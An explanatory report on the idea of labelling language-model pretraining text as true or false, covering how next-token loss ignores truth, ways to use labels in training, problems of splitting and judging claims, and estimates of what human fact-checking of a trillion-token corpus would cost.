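# Labelling language model training data as true or false: cost, scale and the partial alternatives

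## What is a truth label, and why does training text have none?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, which developers collect mostly from the web. The corpus contains encyclopedia articles and court rulings, but also rumours, advertisements and forum posts by people who were mistaken, with no marks to tell the two kinds apart. A truth label would be such a mark, recording a piece of text as true, false or undecided.

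Training text has no truth labels mainly because the training task works without them.

### Next-token prediction

A model reads text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could follow. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did follow. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

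L(x) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so each token adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token predicted with probability 1 adds nothing. With natural logarithms, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69 and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model so that the tokens which occurred become a little more probable.

Take two sentences, one true and one false:

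- The capital of Australia is Canberra.
- The capital of Australia is Sydney.

The first five words are the same and add the same loss. Suppose that at the sixth word the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.2. The true ending then adds a loss of 0.51 and the false one 1.61. The false sentence has the higher loss only because the model found it less likely, and swapping the two probabilities would swap the losses. The formula uses the model's probabilities, not facts about Australia. The adjustment after each sentence doesn't depend on truth either. Each sentence makes its own ending more probable, and the false one raises its ending's score more, because the increase is proportional to one minus the token's probability (0.8 for Sydney, 0.4 for Canberra).

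Over a whole corpus, the model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in the text. If the sentence occurs a hundred times, seventy with Canberra and thirty with Sydney, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which is coming, the lowest possible average loss on the last word is 0.61. The model reaches it by giving Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would be more accurate about Australia but would have a higher loss, 1.39.

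Training text does contain hints about which statements are true. A careless forum post is more likely than an atlas to name Sydney as Australia's capital, and a model that learns this difference lowers its loss. Next-token prediction therefore rewards knowing the facts when they help predict the text, and it rewards knowing other people's mistakes for the same reason.

In ordinary supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with a label y that somebody supplied, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and the loss is −log p(y | x). If the labels are right, a lower loss means more right answers. In pretraining, the next token serves as y. Nobody has to be paid to write these labels because they are already in the text, which is a large part of why corpora could grow as they have. But they record only what the author wrote next, and the data have no label for whether the author was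 right, as OpenAI also pointed out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

### How much text there is to label

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes 23 models in its appendix, and they illustrate how much training datasets have grown. One suite of research models was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an open English-centred corpus. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on about 1.8 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, released a year later, on 15.6 trillion.

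Several developers of open models have since published exact counts: the Qwen team at Alibaba in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), DeepSeek-AI in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Motif Technologies in *Motif 3* (2026).

| Source | Pretraining tokens | Multiple of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3* | about 12.5 trillion | 0.8 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | 1.3 |
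| *DeepSeek-V4* (Pro version) | 33 trillion | 2.2 |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | about 36 trillion | 2.4 |

Thinking Machines Lab gives a higher number, 45 trillion, for its model Inkling, but that figure counts images, audio and video along with text.

The developers of the best-known commercial models disclose much less. European Union law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on a set template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but providers need only give a size band. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) both give "More than 10 trillion tokens" for text. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these filings, found six of eleven models in that top band. The band has no upper limit and includes both GPT-5.5 and a three-billion-parameter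 open model. The largest text corpora may therefore be well above 36 trillion tokens, but outsiders cannot tell.

The estimates below use a round figure of 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is close to the amount of text used to train Llama 3 and towards the low end of recent disclosures, so the estimated costs will be too low for most new models. Costs that grow in proportion to the amount of text can be converted using the last column of the table.

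All these counts are only rough measures of how much text would need labelling. Different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) split the same page into different numbers of tokens. The counts may also include some documents more than once, because they cover all the tokens a model trained on, but a labeller would need to label a repeated document only once.

### Pretraining and later training

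A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, often called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. DeepSeek-AI trained a separate expert model this way for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate the experts.

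Pretraining uses far more data than later training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open models. Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 45 billion in later training, or 0.8 percent as much. For SmolLM3 the figures are about 11 trillion and 37.5 billion, or 0.3 percent. Labelling the later data might therefore be affordable even at a price per token that nobody could afford for the pretraining corpus.

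The border between pretraining and later training is a little fuzzy. NVIDIA trained on 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. The Qwen team trained on over 30 trillion tokens in a general stage, then on about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning. Some authors call such closing stages mid-training, but they count as pretraining here because they use the next-token loss on corpus text.

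### The labels that corpora already have

The Qwen team has labelled text at this scale. It built an annotation system and ran it over more than 30 trillion tokens, marking text for educational value, field, domain and safety, among other things. It then used these labels to choose what went into the training mixture, one piece of text at a time. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training text as filtered for quality and safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions removing duplicates, junk and other low-quality data, and filtering for safety.

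None of these lists includes truth. The descriptions are brief and mostly open-ended, so a developer could be checking some facts without mentioning it, but a developer that checked trillions of tokens for truth would probably say so. More likely, developers don't label truth because it is harder to label than the properties they list. A small classifier can estimate from the page alone whether a passage is educational, but marking the sentence about Sydney as false requires some knowledge of Australia or a way to look it up.

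Developers check correctness in some narrow cases where they already have a reference to check against. NVIDIA generated questions and answers from the United States Code of Federal Regulations for its pretraining data and had a language model evaluate whether each answer was correct. Those evaluations are close to truth labels, but they apply to text that NVIDIA had produced from a known source.

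### Four uses of a label

A label affects a model only if a developer uses it in training. The four main ways to do this are to drop the text, weight it, tag it, or turn the label into a reward. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) defined and tested the first three for pretraining, using an automatic score R for each segment of text (a sentence or a line of code). For truth, R could be 1 for a true segment and 0 for a false one.

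Dropping documents is the bluntest method. A document whose average score exceeds a threshold gets the ordinary loss, and any other document gets a loss of zero. In practice, the developer discards the zero-loss documents and trains the model on the rest more often. If every Sydney sentence disappears from the corpus, the best predicted probability for Canberra rises from 0.7 to 1. But an article with nineteen true sentences and one false one averages 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the false sentence, and a threshold of 0.96 discards the nineteen true ones along with it.

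Weighting keeps all the text and changes how much each piece counts. The loss on a segment is multiplied by exp(R/β), where the developer chooses β. A small β makes good segments count far more than bad ones, and the difference shrinks as β grows. At β = 0.43, a true sentence counts ten times as much as a false one. The thirty Sydneys then count as three, and the best prediction for Canberra is 70/73, or 0.96. Korbak and colleagues also tried a harsher method, unlikelihood training, which makes the tokens in bad segments less probable. Dropping and weighting can also be used after pretraining. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies nearly the same two formulas to scored answers at that stage.

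In tagging, the developer inserts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment of the training text and trains on everything with the ordinary loss. When the model is used, its input starts with the "good" marker. If the labels are accurate, the model can learn to name Canberra as Australia's capital after the "good" marker and Sydney after the "bad" one, while still learning other things from the false text, including common misconceptions. A false sentence marked "good" does more harm than an untagged one, because it trains the model to produce a falsehood after the marker used to request the truth.

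In the fourth use, people or software judge text that the model has written. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and their choices were used to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preference. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards continuations that the reward model scored highly. If a true sentence gets a reward of 1 and a false one gets 0, the expected reward on the Australian sentence is the probability that the model writes "Canberra". The model therefore does best by always writing "Canberra", however often "Sydney" appeared in the corpus. This holds only if the reward tracks truth, and labellers may prefer one answer over three others for some other reason.

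Among the pretraining methods that Korbak and colleagues compared, tagging gave the best trade-off between removing unwanted output and preserving general ability. On their toxicity test, the average score fell from 0.0141 under ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with tagging. They also found that tagging single segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about 4,500 times fewer than in the round example. Falsehoods come first in the paper's list of things that models should not imitate, but the experiments covered toxic language, personal information and Python coding style, which cheap software can score from the text itself. The results are decent evidence on how to use labels once they exist, but little evidence on whether truth labels would be accurate enough to work the same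 way.

Most practical proposals don't involve labelling every statement. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggested training on curated texts and on people's judgements of truth. Curated data is text that developers select for its origin or quality without checking each statement. Human feedback is people's ratings of a model's answers, which developers use to train the model after pretraining. In automated checking, the labels come from software, usually a language model with access to a search engine or a reference text.

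## Which parts of a web corpus can be true or false?

A truth label could be attached to a token, a sentence, a paragraph, a whole document, or a short statement extracted from the text. Most of these units either have no truth value or mix true and false statements. Plenty of web text makes no factual claim, or makes one that nobody could check.

### Tokens, paragraphs and documents

Oleg Trott proposed on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI safety among other topics, that some internet text be marked as true or false and the rest left as unknown. A commenter doubted that anyone could perfectly label as much data as pretraining uses. Trott replied that he needed only enough labels to teach a model the difference, assuming a future algorithm that learns from about as few examples as people do. Another objection was that individual tokens don't have truth values. Trott answered in *All of Oleg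 Trott's Comments + Replies* that a developer could instead label each paragraph or sentence by putting a "true", "false", "unknown" or perhaps "mixed" marker in front of it. This is the tagging method that Korbak and colleagues tested, applied to truth.

A single token such as "Sydney" is neither true nor false, but this is a minor objection to labelling, because a marker in front of a sentence can still affect what the model learns from every token in it. Paragraphs are a bigger problem because many of them are partly true.

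Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured in *FACTSCORE* how often this happens in text written by language models. They had ChatGPT and two other systems write biographies, which people checked against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 atomic claims (short statements that each contain one piece of information), and 40 percent of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. If each sentence independently has a 40 percent chance of being mixed, the chance that a five-sentence paragraph has no mixed sentences is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Trott's "mixed" marker would then go on nearly every paragraph, so a model would learn very little from it.

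A 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote those biographies, and only 58 percent of its claims were supported. People writing about things they know presumably do better, but documents are long enough for even rare errors to matter. Suppose that 99 percent of the claims on the web are true and that the errors fall at random. A page of 25 sentences with 4.4 claims each holds 110 claims, and the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹¹⁰, or 33 percent. Real errors cluster. ChatGPT's clearly did, because 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, and almost 90 percent would have if the errors had been random. Clustering could raise the share of error-free pages well above a third, but one label for a whole page would still often be wrong about part of it.

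*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to label 23.6 billion whole web pages for technical correctness. The model gave each page one of five grades, from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct", or "indeterminate" if the page had too little context to judge. These grades are probably the closest thing to truth labels published at such a scale. A page with small mistakes can count as "mostly correct" instead of having to be labelled simply true or false, but the grade doesn't show where the mistakes are. The model also judged each page from its text alone, so it could easily miss a wrong date in an otherwise careful article.

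### Atomic claims

Min and colleagues chose atomic claims because coarser labels throw information away. If one error makes a whole biography false, a biography with two thirds of its claims supported gets the same score, zero, as one with a tenth supported. A "partly supported" label would separate them from the perfect ones, but annotators would have to judge how much support is enough, and they may disagree. With atomic claims, each decision is smaller. For a text y with a list of atomic claims A and a reference source C, the factual precision is

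f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[a is supported by C]

where the sum runs over every claim a in the list. In words, count the supported claims and divide by the number of claims.

Labelling this precisely requires a huge number of labels. ChatGPT's biographies had about one claim for every 4.5 words. At that rate, the corpus of roughly 11 trillion words would contain about 2.5 trillion atomic claims. The real number is probably lower, because biographies contain more facts than most writing, but even a tenth of it would be about 250 billion claims.

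### One paragraph, step by step

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that a travel blog might contain:

> I moved to Canberra in 2016. It's the capital of Australia, and Walter Burley Griffin, an English architect, won the competition to design it in 1912. The light rail opened last year, so leave your car at home. I think it's the nicest city in the country. My detective novel starts there, with the prime minister face down in the lake.

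The second sentence can be split into at least four claims: Canberra is the capital, Griffin was English, Griffin was an architect, and Griffin won the competition in 1912. Somebody else might split the last one into two, the win and the year. People often differ in this way. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues had three linguists annotate the same 100 Hebrew sentences from Israel's parliament, and all three found the same set of claims in only 65. Min and colleagues saved time by having a language model propose the split and people revise it.

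**Each claim needs to be self-contained.** "It's the capital of Australia" needs "Canberra" in place of "it", and "the lake" needs a name. In *FactBench*, a test of how factual chatbots' answers are, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model make these edits with as few changes as possible. Some claims are hard to make self-contained because they build on earlier mistakes. If the blog went on to say that Griffin's English childhood shaped his plan, the new claim would presuppose the old error. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such claims as "irrelevant", a separate category from "unsupported".

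**Labelling should cover only factual claims.** "Leave your car at home" is an instruction, "the nicest city in the country" is an opinion, and the dead prime minister is fiction. *FactBench* sorts text into types such as fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer and question, and checks only the facts and claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a similar filter, which removed a speculative sentence containing "could", a travel recommendation, and a remark that many discoveries had changed our understanding, which didn't name any of them.

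Text set aside because it has no truth value can still do harm. For example, a model could learn bad gardening from "Water your cactus every day". Fiction that fills a whole page is easier to handle, because a developer can remove it by page type before splitting any sentences. *Essential-Web v1.0* has labels for page types, including creative writing, product pages, user reviews and tutorials. Those labels wouldn't catch the novel here, which takes up one sentence of a blog.

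Some claims can be labelled true or false only if the labeller knows when they were written. Canberra's first light rail line opened in April 2019, so a page saying it opened "last year" is right if it was written in 2020 and wrong if it was written in 2022. Goldin and colleagues could resolve words like "yesterday" because every parliamentary session has a date. Many web pages don't have a reliable date, and the date a crawler copied a page shows only that the text was written by then. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) adds a "timeliness" label to web documents for how long their information stays useful. This could help a developer find the pages where dates matter most, though it doesn't supply the dates.

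**Label the rest.** Assume the page dates from 2020.

| Piece of text, rewritten | Result |
|---|---|
| The blog's author moved to Canberra in 2016 | undecided |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia (in 2020) | true |
| Walter Burley Griffin was English | false (he was American) |
| Walter Burley Griffin was an architect | true |
| Walter Burley Griffin won the competition to design Canberra in 1912 | true |
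| Canberra's light rail opened in 2019 | true |
| Leave your car at home | set aside (instruction) |
| Canberra is the nicest city in Australia | set aside (opinion) |
| The author's detective novel starts in Canberra | undecided |
| The prime minister is face down in the lake | set aside (fiction) |

Five sentences contain seven checkable claims, of which four are true, one is false and two are undecided. The paragraph's factual precision is 4/5, or 0.80, if we exclude the undecided claims, and 4/7, or 0.57, if we count them as unsupported.

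The developer still has to map these labels onto the original text, because the model trains on the blog, not the rewritten claims. One option is to ignore the loss on the word "English" and keep everything else. That works when the error is in a single word, but if the blog dated from 2022, the light rail sentence would be false without any particular word being wrong. Another option is to give each sentence a score equal to its share of true claims, which is 0.75 for the sentence about Griffin. Under the earlier weighting formula, with β at 0.43, that sentence would count 56 percent as much as a fully true one. The model would learn less from "English", but also less from "capital of Australia".

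### Why two labels are too few

Some claims in a web corpus can't be checked, such as when an anonymous blogger moved house. A labeller who can only choose "true" or "false" has to guess or else treat missing evidence as evidence of falsehood. The second policy can put very different kinds of claims under the same label. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as not supported, all from Perplexity, a system that combines a language model with a search engine. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the relevant Wikipedia page didn't mention something that it would probably have mentioned if true. Five were subjective, three were annotation errors, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. The sample is tiny, but fewer than half of the "not supported" claims in it were demonstrably false.

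*FactBench* uses three labels: supported, unsupported (when the evidence refutes the claim) and undecidable (when the evidence is inconclusive). A claim can be undecidable because it is ambiguous, partly correct or missing context, or because it is true but a web search doesn't find the proof. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a claim that two graphics cards differ only slightly in memory bandwidth. Both bandwidths are easy to find, but a checker also has to decide what "slightly" means.

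The third label, for undecidable claims, changed how they interpreted one result. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored slightly lower on factual precision than the smaller one at all three levels of difficulty, although a lower proportion of its claims were unsupported. It used more words such as "solid" and "well-known", which put more of its claims in the undecidable group. With only two labels, the larger model would have looked more error-prone, although the difference was mostly due to its more effusive wording.

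A developer then has to decide how to treat undecidable text in training. In a separate score for whole responses, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count an undecidable claim as half as bad as an unsupported one, which is reasonable but only a convention. Dropping all undecidable text from a corpus would remove most of what people write about their own lives. Keeping it with an "unknown" marker, as Trott suggested, seems safer.

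Some ambiguous claims could get a score between true and false. Evans and colleagues discuss the sentence "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. They suggest scoring each interpretation and weighting that score by how likely a reader is to understand the sentence that way. If nine readers in ten take "biggest" to mean "tallest", the sentence scores 0.9.

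### How well annotators agree

Percentages of agreement can flatter annotators, because two people who label nearly everything "true" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agreed and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that reads the same way.

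| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | whether Wikipedia supports a claim | 88 to 96 percent |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | whether the web supports a claim | 85.9 percent, kappa 0.57 |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | whether a claim is checkable and self-contained | kappa 0.53 |
| Goldin and colleagues | whether a claim is worth checking | kappa 0.58 |
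| *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* | whether a sentence contains anything verifiable | alpha 0.44, rising to 0.72 |

Agreement between annotators was highest in the easiest setting, biographies checked against one encyclopedia. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they are specific and rarely debatable. When annotators checked answers to ordinary chatbot questions against the whole web, they agreed on 85.9 percent of claims, but a kappa of 0.57 implies that they would have agreed on about 67 percent by chance. They could label a claim only as factual or other, so the result doesn't show whether people can reliably separate unsupported claims from undecidable ones.

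The alpha of 0.44 comes from a first practice round, and agreement on the same task rose with practice to 0.54 in the second round and 0.72 in the final one. The remaining disagreement could still be a serious problem for a corpus that is mostly true. When two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 14 percent of claims means that the average annotator is wrong on at least 7 percent. Suppose a labeller makes mistakes at that rate on true and false claims alike, in a corpus where 1 percent of claims are false. Out of 10,000 claims, the labeller would correctly mark 93 as false and wrongly mark 693, so almost nine in ten "false" labels would be on true statements. Having several people check each "false" label would fix much of this, but it would make labelling more expensive.

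It isn't clear that language models can reliably decide which sentences to check. Goldin and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to label sentences as worth checking, not worth checking or not a factual proposition. The models matched the annotators' majority label on 28.6 to 60.7 percent of sentences, depending on the model and the prompt, while random guessing would match about 33 percent. Prompts with several worked examples gave the best results. Small Hebrew models that the team trained on its own annotations reached 77 to 79 percent on the same sentences.

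This is weak evidence about current models, because the test had only 56 sentences, all in Hebrew, and both GPT models are now very old. The categories are also a poor match for truth labelling. In some of the prompts, "not worth checking" covers both obvious truths, such as the sun rising in the east, and matters of taste, such as a favourite flavour of ice cream. A truth labeller would need to separate the two. Checking the claims themselves is a different task, and how accurately newer software can do it depends on the search tools and references as well as the model.

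Whole-page labels have a similar weakness. The model that produced the training labels for *Essential-Web v1.0* had a kappa of 0.52 against two stronger models on technical correctness, its lowest across twelve categories. The small model trained on those labels scored 0.72 on technical correctness and 0.83 to 0.88 on page type. It seems much easier to agree that a page is a product listing than to agree on whether it is correct. The reference labels also came from language models, so even perfect agreement could include shared mistakes.

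### Who decides contested claims?

People can also share mistakes or a political outlook. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues worry about what happens when an institution has the job of ruling on truth, and they mention Orwell's Ministry of Truth. They were writing about statements by AI systems, but the worry also applies to training labels. In their scenario, a faction appoints sympathetic judges, whose slanted rulings persist because later judges follow precedent or rely on AI systems that earlier judges approved. Incompetence could have the same effect.

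"Truthful AI" mainly answers this with a modest standard, which would penalise "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, and allow almost any opinion that comes with suitable caveats. An unqualified assertion that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would fail because informed people reasonably disagree, but the same claim would pass if the system presented it as one reading of the evidence and mentioned the disagreement. Even a claim that the Earth is flat could pass if the system added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise.

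Evans and colleagues also suggest that judges at these institutions rely on evidence over precedent, publish their reasoning where possible, and treat many rulings as provisional. Several bodies would be harder for one group to control than a single body, although they admit that having more bodies also raises the chance that somebody captures at least one. Decentralised systems such as Wikipedia and prediction markets might resist capture better. Forethought's *Design Sketches* has similar ideas, including public track records for people who make claims and notes on misleading content anywhere on the internet, with notes chosen because a large proportion of readers find them helpful.

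These safeguards would be weaker for a training corpus. A chatbot can add a caveat to its answer, but a forum post from 2012 is already written, so the labeller would have to mark an overconfident post as undecided or leave it alone. Evans and colleagues also imagine cheap software handling routine cases while panels of experts or citizens examine the rare hard ones. With trillions of claims and no users to complain, the software would handle almost every claim alone. Correcting a label later wouldn't change a model that had already trained on it. Tagging would do somewhat less damage than deletion, since a wrongly tagged argument stays in the corpus.

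Marking every controversial claim as undecided wouldn't keep politics out of the labels. Evans and colleagues point out that political pressure and real uncertainty often coincide, as with the minimum wage, but not always. Evolution is politically contested in some places although the evidence for it is overwhelming. If controversy were enough for an "undecided" label, a pressure group could get one for a well-established fact by publicly disputing it. Someone would still have to judge which disputes are about the evidence.

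Min and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by asking whether a named source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. They argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that readers trust. An outsider can check such a label by opening the source. People can still dispute the choice of source, but that is at least one visible decision instead of trillions of hidden ones. The method assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, and a mixture of newspapers, journals and government sites certainly would. For contested claims, a developer could store a separate label for each source without resolving the contradictions.

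## What would it cost to have people check the corpus?

Paying people to check a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $320 billion if all of the text were as easy to check as short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Most web text is harder to check, but a lot of it repeats claims from elsewhere or makes no factual claims, so people wouldn't need to check all of it.

### The bill for 505 biographies

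The $320 billion comes from scaling up what Min and colleagues paid. They asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people and got 505 biographies, because the systems declined some requests. Freelancers hired through Upwork, an online marketplace, checked the biographies for $15 to $25 an hour. One group revised the lists of atomic claims. Another, whose members had listed fact-checking as an expertise and passed a two-hour qualification test, labelled the claims.

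These checkers could use only English Wikipedia, not their own knowledge. They selected a supporting Wikipedia sentence for each supported claim and rewrote biography sentences that contained errors. To save time, each task covered three biographies of the same person. A task took about 25 minutes, or a little over 8 minutes per biography. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure of about 9 minutes and puts the total bill at about $2,000.

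That is $4 per biography. Wages for 8 minutes of checking come to only $2 to $3.50, so the rest presumably went on fees, splitting the claims and having two people label a tenth of the data. Min and colleagues put the cost of 6,500 more biographies at $26,000 in their abstract, or $4 each, but at $65,000 for nearly the same set in their conclusion. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it fits the $2,000 bill.

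The biographies averaged about 140 words and 34 claims, so a claim took about 15 seconds and cost 12 cents.

### Scaling up to 15 trillion tokens

The cost of checking a corpus at this price is

cost = (tokens × words per token ÷ words per passage) × price per passage

= (15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 140) × $4 ≈ $320 billion

This estimate covers about 80 billion passages. Checking three passages takes 25 minutes, so checking them all would take about 11 billion hours. The hours and the cost grow in proportion to the corpus, so checking the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3 would cost about $770 billion.

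Hiring enough people might be harder than finding the money to pay them. At 2,000 working hours a year, 11 billion hours is a year of full-time work for 5.6 million people. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, later put its network at over 100,000 people and its payments to them at more than $4 million a day. Working full time, 100,000 people would need 56 years to check the corpus. Mercor's chief executive also said that AI developers already wanted three to four times as much work as the company could supply. A project needing millions of checkers would therefore probably push up wages, an effect the formula leaves out.

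### What a developer could skip

Text without factual claims would not need checking. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) found factual statements in 277 of 311 sentences from chatbot answers, and judged 661 of 678 atomic claims worth checking. But they deliberately chose answers full of factual claims. Fiction, opinions, instructions and sales talk must make up a larger share of the web than of these answers. If half the text needed no checking, the bill would fall to $160 billion, plus the cost of finding that half.

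A developer could pay someone to check "Canberra is the capital of Australia" once and then copy the label to every page that repeats it. If each claim appeared ten times on average, this would cut the bill to $32 billion.

Ten is only a guess. An optimistic alternative is that claims follow Zipf's law, a pattern in word frequencies where the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The corpus's roughly 2.5 trillion claims would then be repetitions of about 100 billion different ones, and checking each of those once would cost about $12 billion. Checking only the most common one percent would cost far less and still cover 82 percent of all occurrences. But whole claims almost certainly repeat less than single words do, so the real saving is probably much smaller.

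To copy labels, software would have to recognise the same claim in different words and detect when a claim like "the light rail opened last year" is true on one page and false on another. Checking claims separately would also be slower, because the 15-second pace depended on people checking 34 claims about one person with the right Wikipedia page already open. Grouping claims by subject would recover some of that speed.

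The savings would also be largest for widely repeated facts, where labels matter least because models usually get those facts right already. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's factual precision was 80 percent for the most frequently mentioned people and 16 percent for the rarest. Claims about obscure people don't repeat much, so a developer would still have to pay to have most of them checked individually.

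### More than one checker per claim

Having three people label each claim would roughly triple the cost to $960 billion and the time to 33 billion hours. A cheaper option is to have one person label each claim and two more review only the claims marked false.

Take the earlier labeller with a 7 percent error rate, who marks 786 of 10,000 claims as false when only 100 are. Two more checks on each of the 786 would add only about 16 percent to the cost, for a total of about $370 billion. If the three people make independent errors, the results depend a lot on how the developer combines their votes:

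| Rule for keeping a "false" label | False claims caught (of 100) | True claims wrongly marked false |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller, no review | 93 | 693 |
| At least two of three agree | 93 | 94 |
| All three agree | 80 | 3 |

If a majority vote of three checkers decides each label, half of the claims labelled false are still true. Requiring all three to agree removes almost all of these errors, but misses a fifth of the false claims.

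Real errors wouldn't be independent. Min and colleagues examined claims on which two annotators had disagreed and attributed 21 percent of the disagreements to mistakes. About 70 percent were debatable, such as whether an actor who produced one music video "was a producer". More annotators would catch the mistakes, but they could easily split on the debatable claims too.

### What checkers earn

The $4 price is about $29 per hour of checking, close to the going rate for general AI training work. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for early 2026, with a range from $12 to over $200. Eleven billion hours at $31 would cost about $350 billion.

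Specialists cost much more. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's website listed average pay of $86 an hour for its experts. Dagens PS later found an average of $111 on the site, with doctors offered $110 to $250 and lawyers $60 to $150. At $111 an hour, checking the corpus would cost $1.2 trillion. Mercor uses these figures to attract applicants, so they may be too high. Dagens PS also relays reports from data labellers who earned as little as €3 an hour.

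Checking most claims doesn't take a doctor or a lawyer, so a developer could save money by reserving experts for the difficult ones. If experts at $111 an hour did 5 percent of the work, the total cost would rise only to about $370 billion.

The developer would need to know which claims are difficult, though, and the cheap checkers may not recognise them. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), crowd workers and volunteers judged difficulty poorly, and their ratings didn't closely match how accurately they checked the claims. They also tended to rely on a general understanding of a claim, whereas a professional would verify every detail. For a claim about a product's sales, for example, a professional might find out the exact year, the countries covered and whether the figures include online shops.

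### Harder topics than biographies

A biography of someone with a Wikipedia page is about as easy to fact-check as any text. The checker knows where to look and has a rule for claims Wikipedia doesn't cover. Even here, the rule misses some claims that other sources support. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about relatively obscure people that had been marked unsupported, and found support for three.

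Wang and colleagues checked answers to more varied questions. Their ten annotators ranged from master's students to professors, all familiar with fact-checking. Without special software, they needed about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer and over four hours for a 400-word one. With a tool that proposed the claims and supplied five pieces of evidence for each, they needed 15 to 30 minutes for 50 to 150 words. The supplied evidence wasn't enough for 222 of the 661 claims, so annotators had to search for more themselves.

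These times include correcting the answers, but so do Min and colleagues'. At the midpoints of Wang and colleagues' ranges, checking the whole corpus would take 42 billion hours with the tool (22.5 minutes per 100 words) and about 140 billion hours without it. At $29 an hour, checking it with the tool would cost $1.2 trillion.

Annotators worked at a similar speed in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The study collected language models' answers to 85 questions about misinformation that had circulated on social media in Japan, and split them into 1,952 claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim, each spending about three minutes on it and looking at up to ten preselected web pages. The work took 294 hours and cost $14,632, or $7.50 for all three judgements on a claim. That is about sixty times the 12 cents for a claim in a biography,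 although the 12 cents paid for little more than one judgement.

Even at that price, many claims stayed undecided. Niwa and colleagues had 1,913 claims left after removing duplicates and unclear ones. They classed 29 percent as lacking enough information and another 9 percent as impossible to call true or false. Only two claims had no pages to check, so the problem was mostly that the pages didn't settle the matter. The cost per claim labelled true or false was about $12.40. Letting annotators search freely might have settled more claims, but it would have taken longer.

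Other projects have found cheaper methods. In *CoVERT* (2022), crowd workers paid £7.50 an hour checked tweets about COVID-19 at £0.25 per tweet. If they found nothing after two minutes of searching, they marked the claim as non-verifiable. The time limit keeps costs predictable, but it means that claims that take longer to check are left undecided. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual dataset for detecting model errors, reports the fastest pace, roughly 350 claims an hour, with a simple choice between "correct" and "incorrect".

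| Source | What people checked | Time per claim and person |
|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | model answers, as correct or incorrect | 10 seconds |
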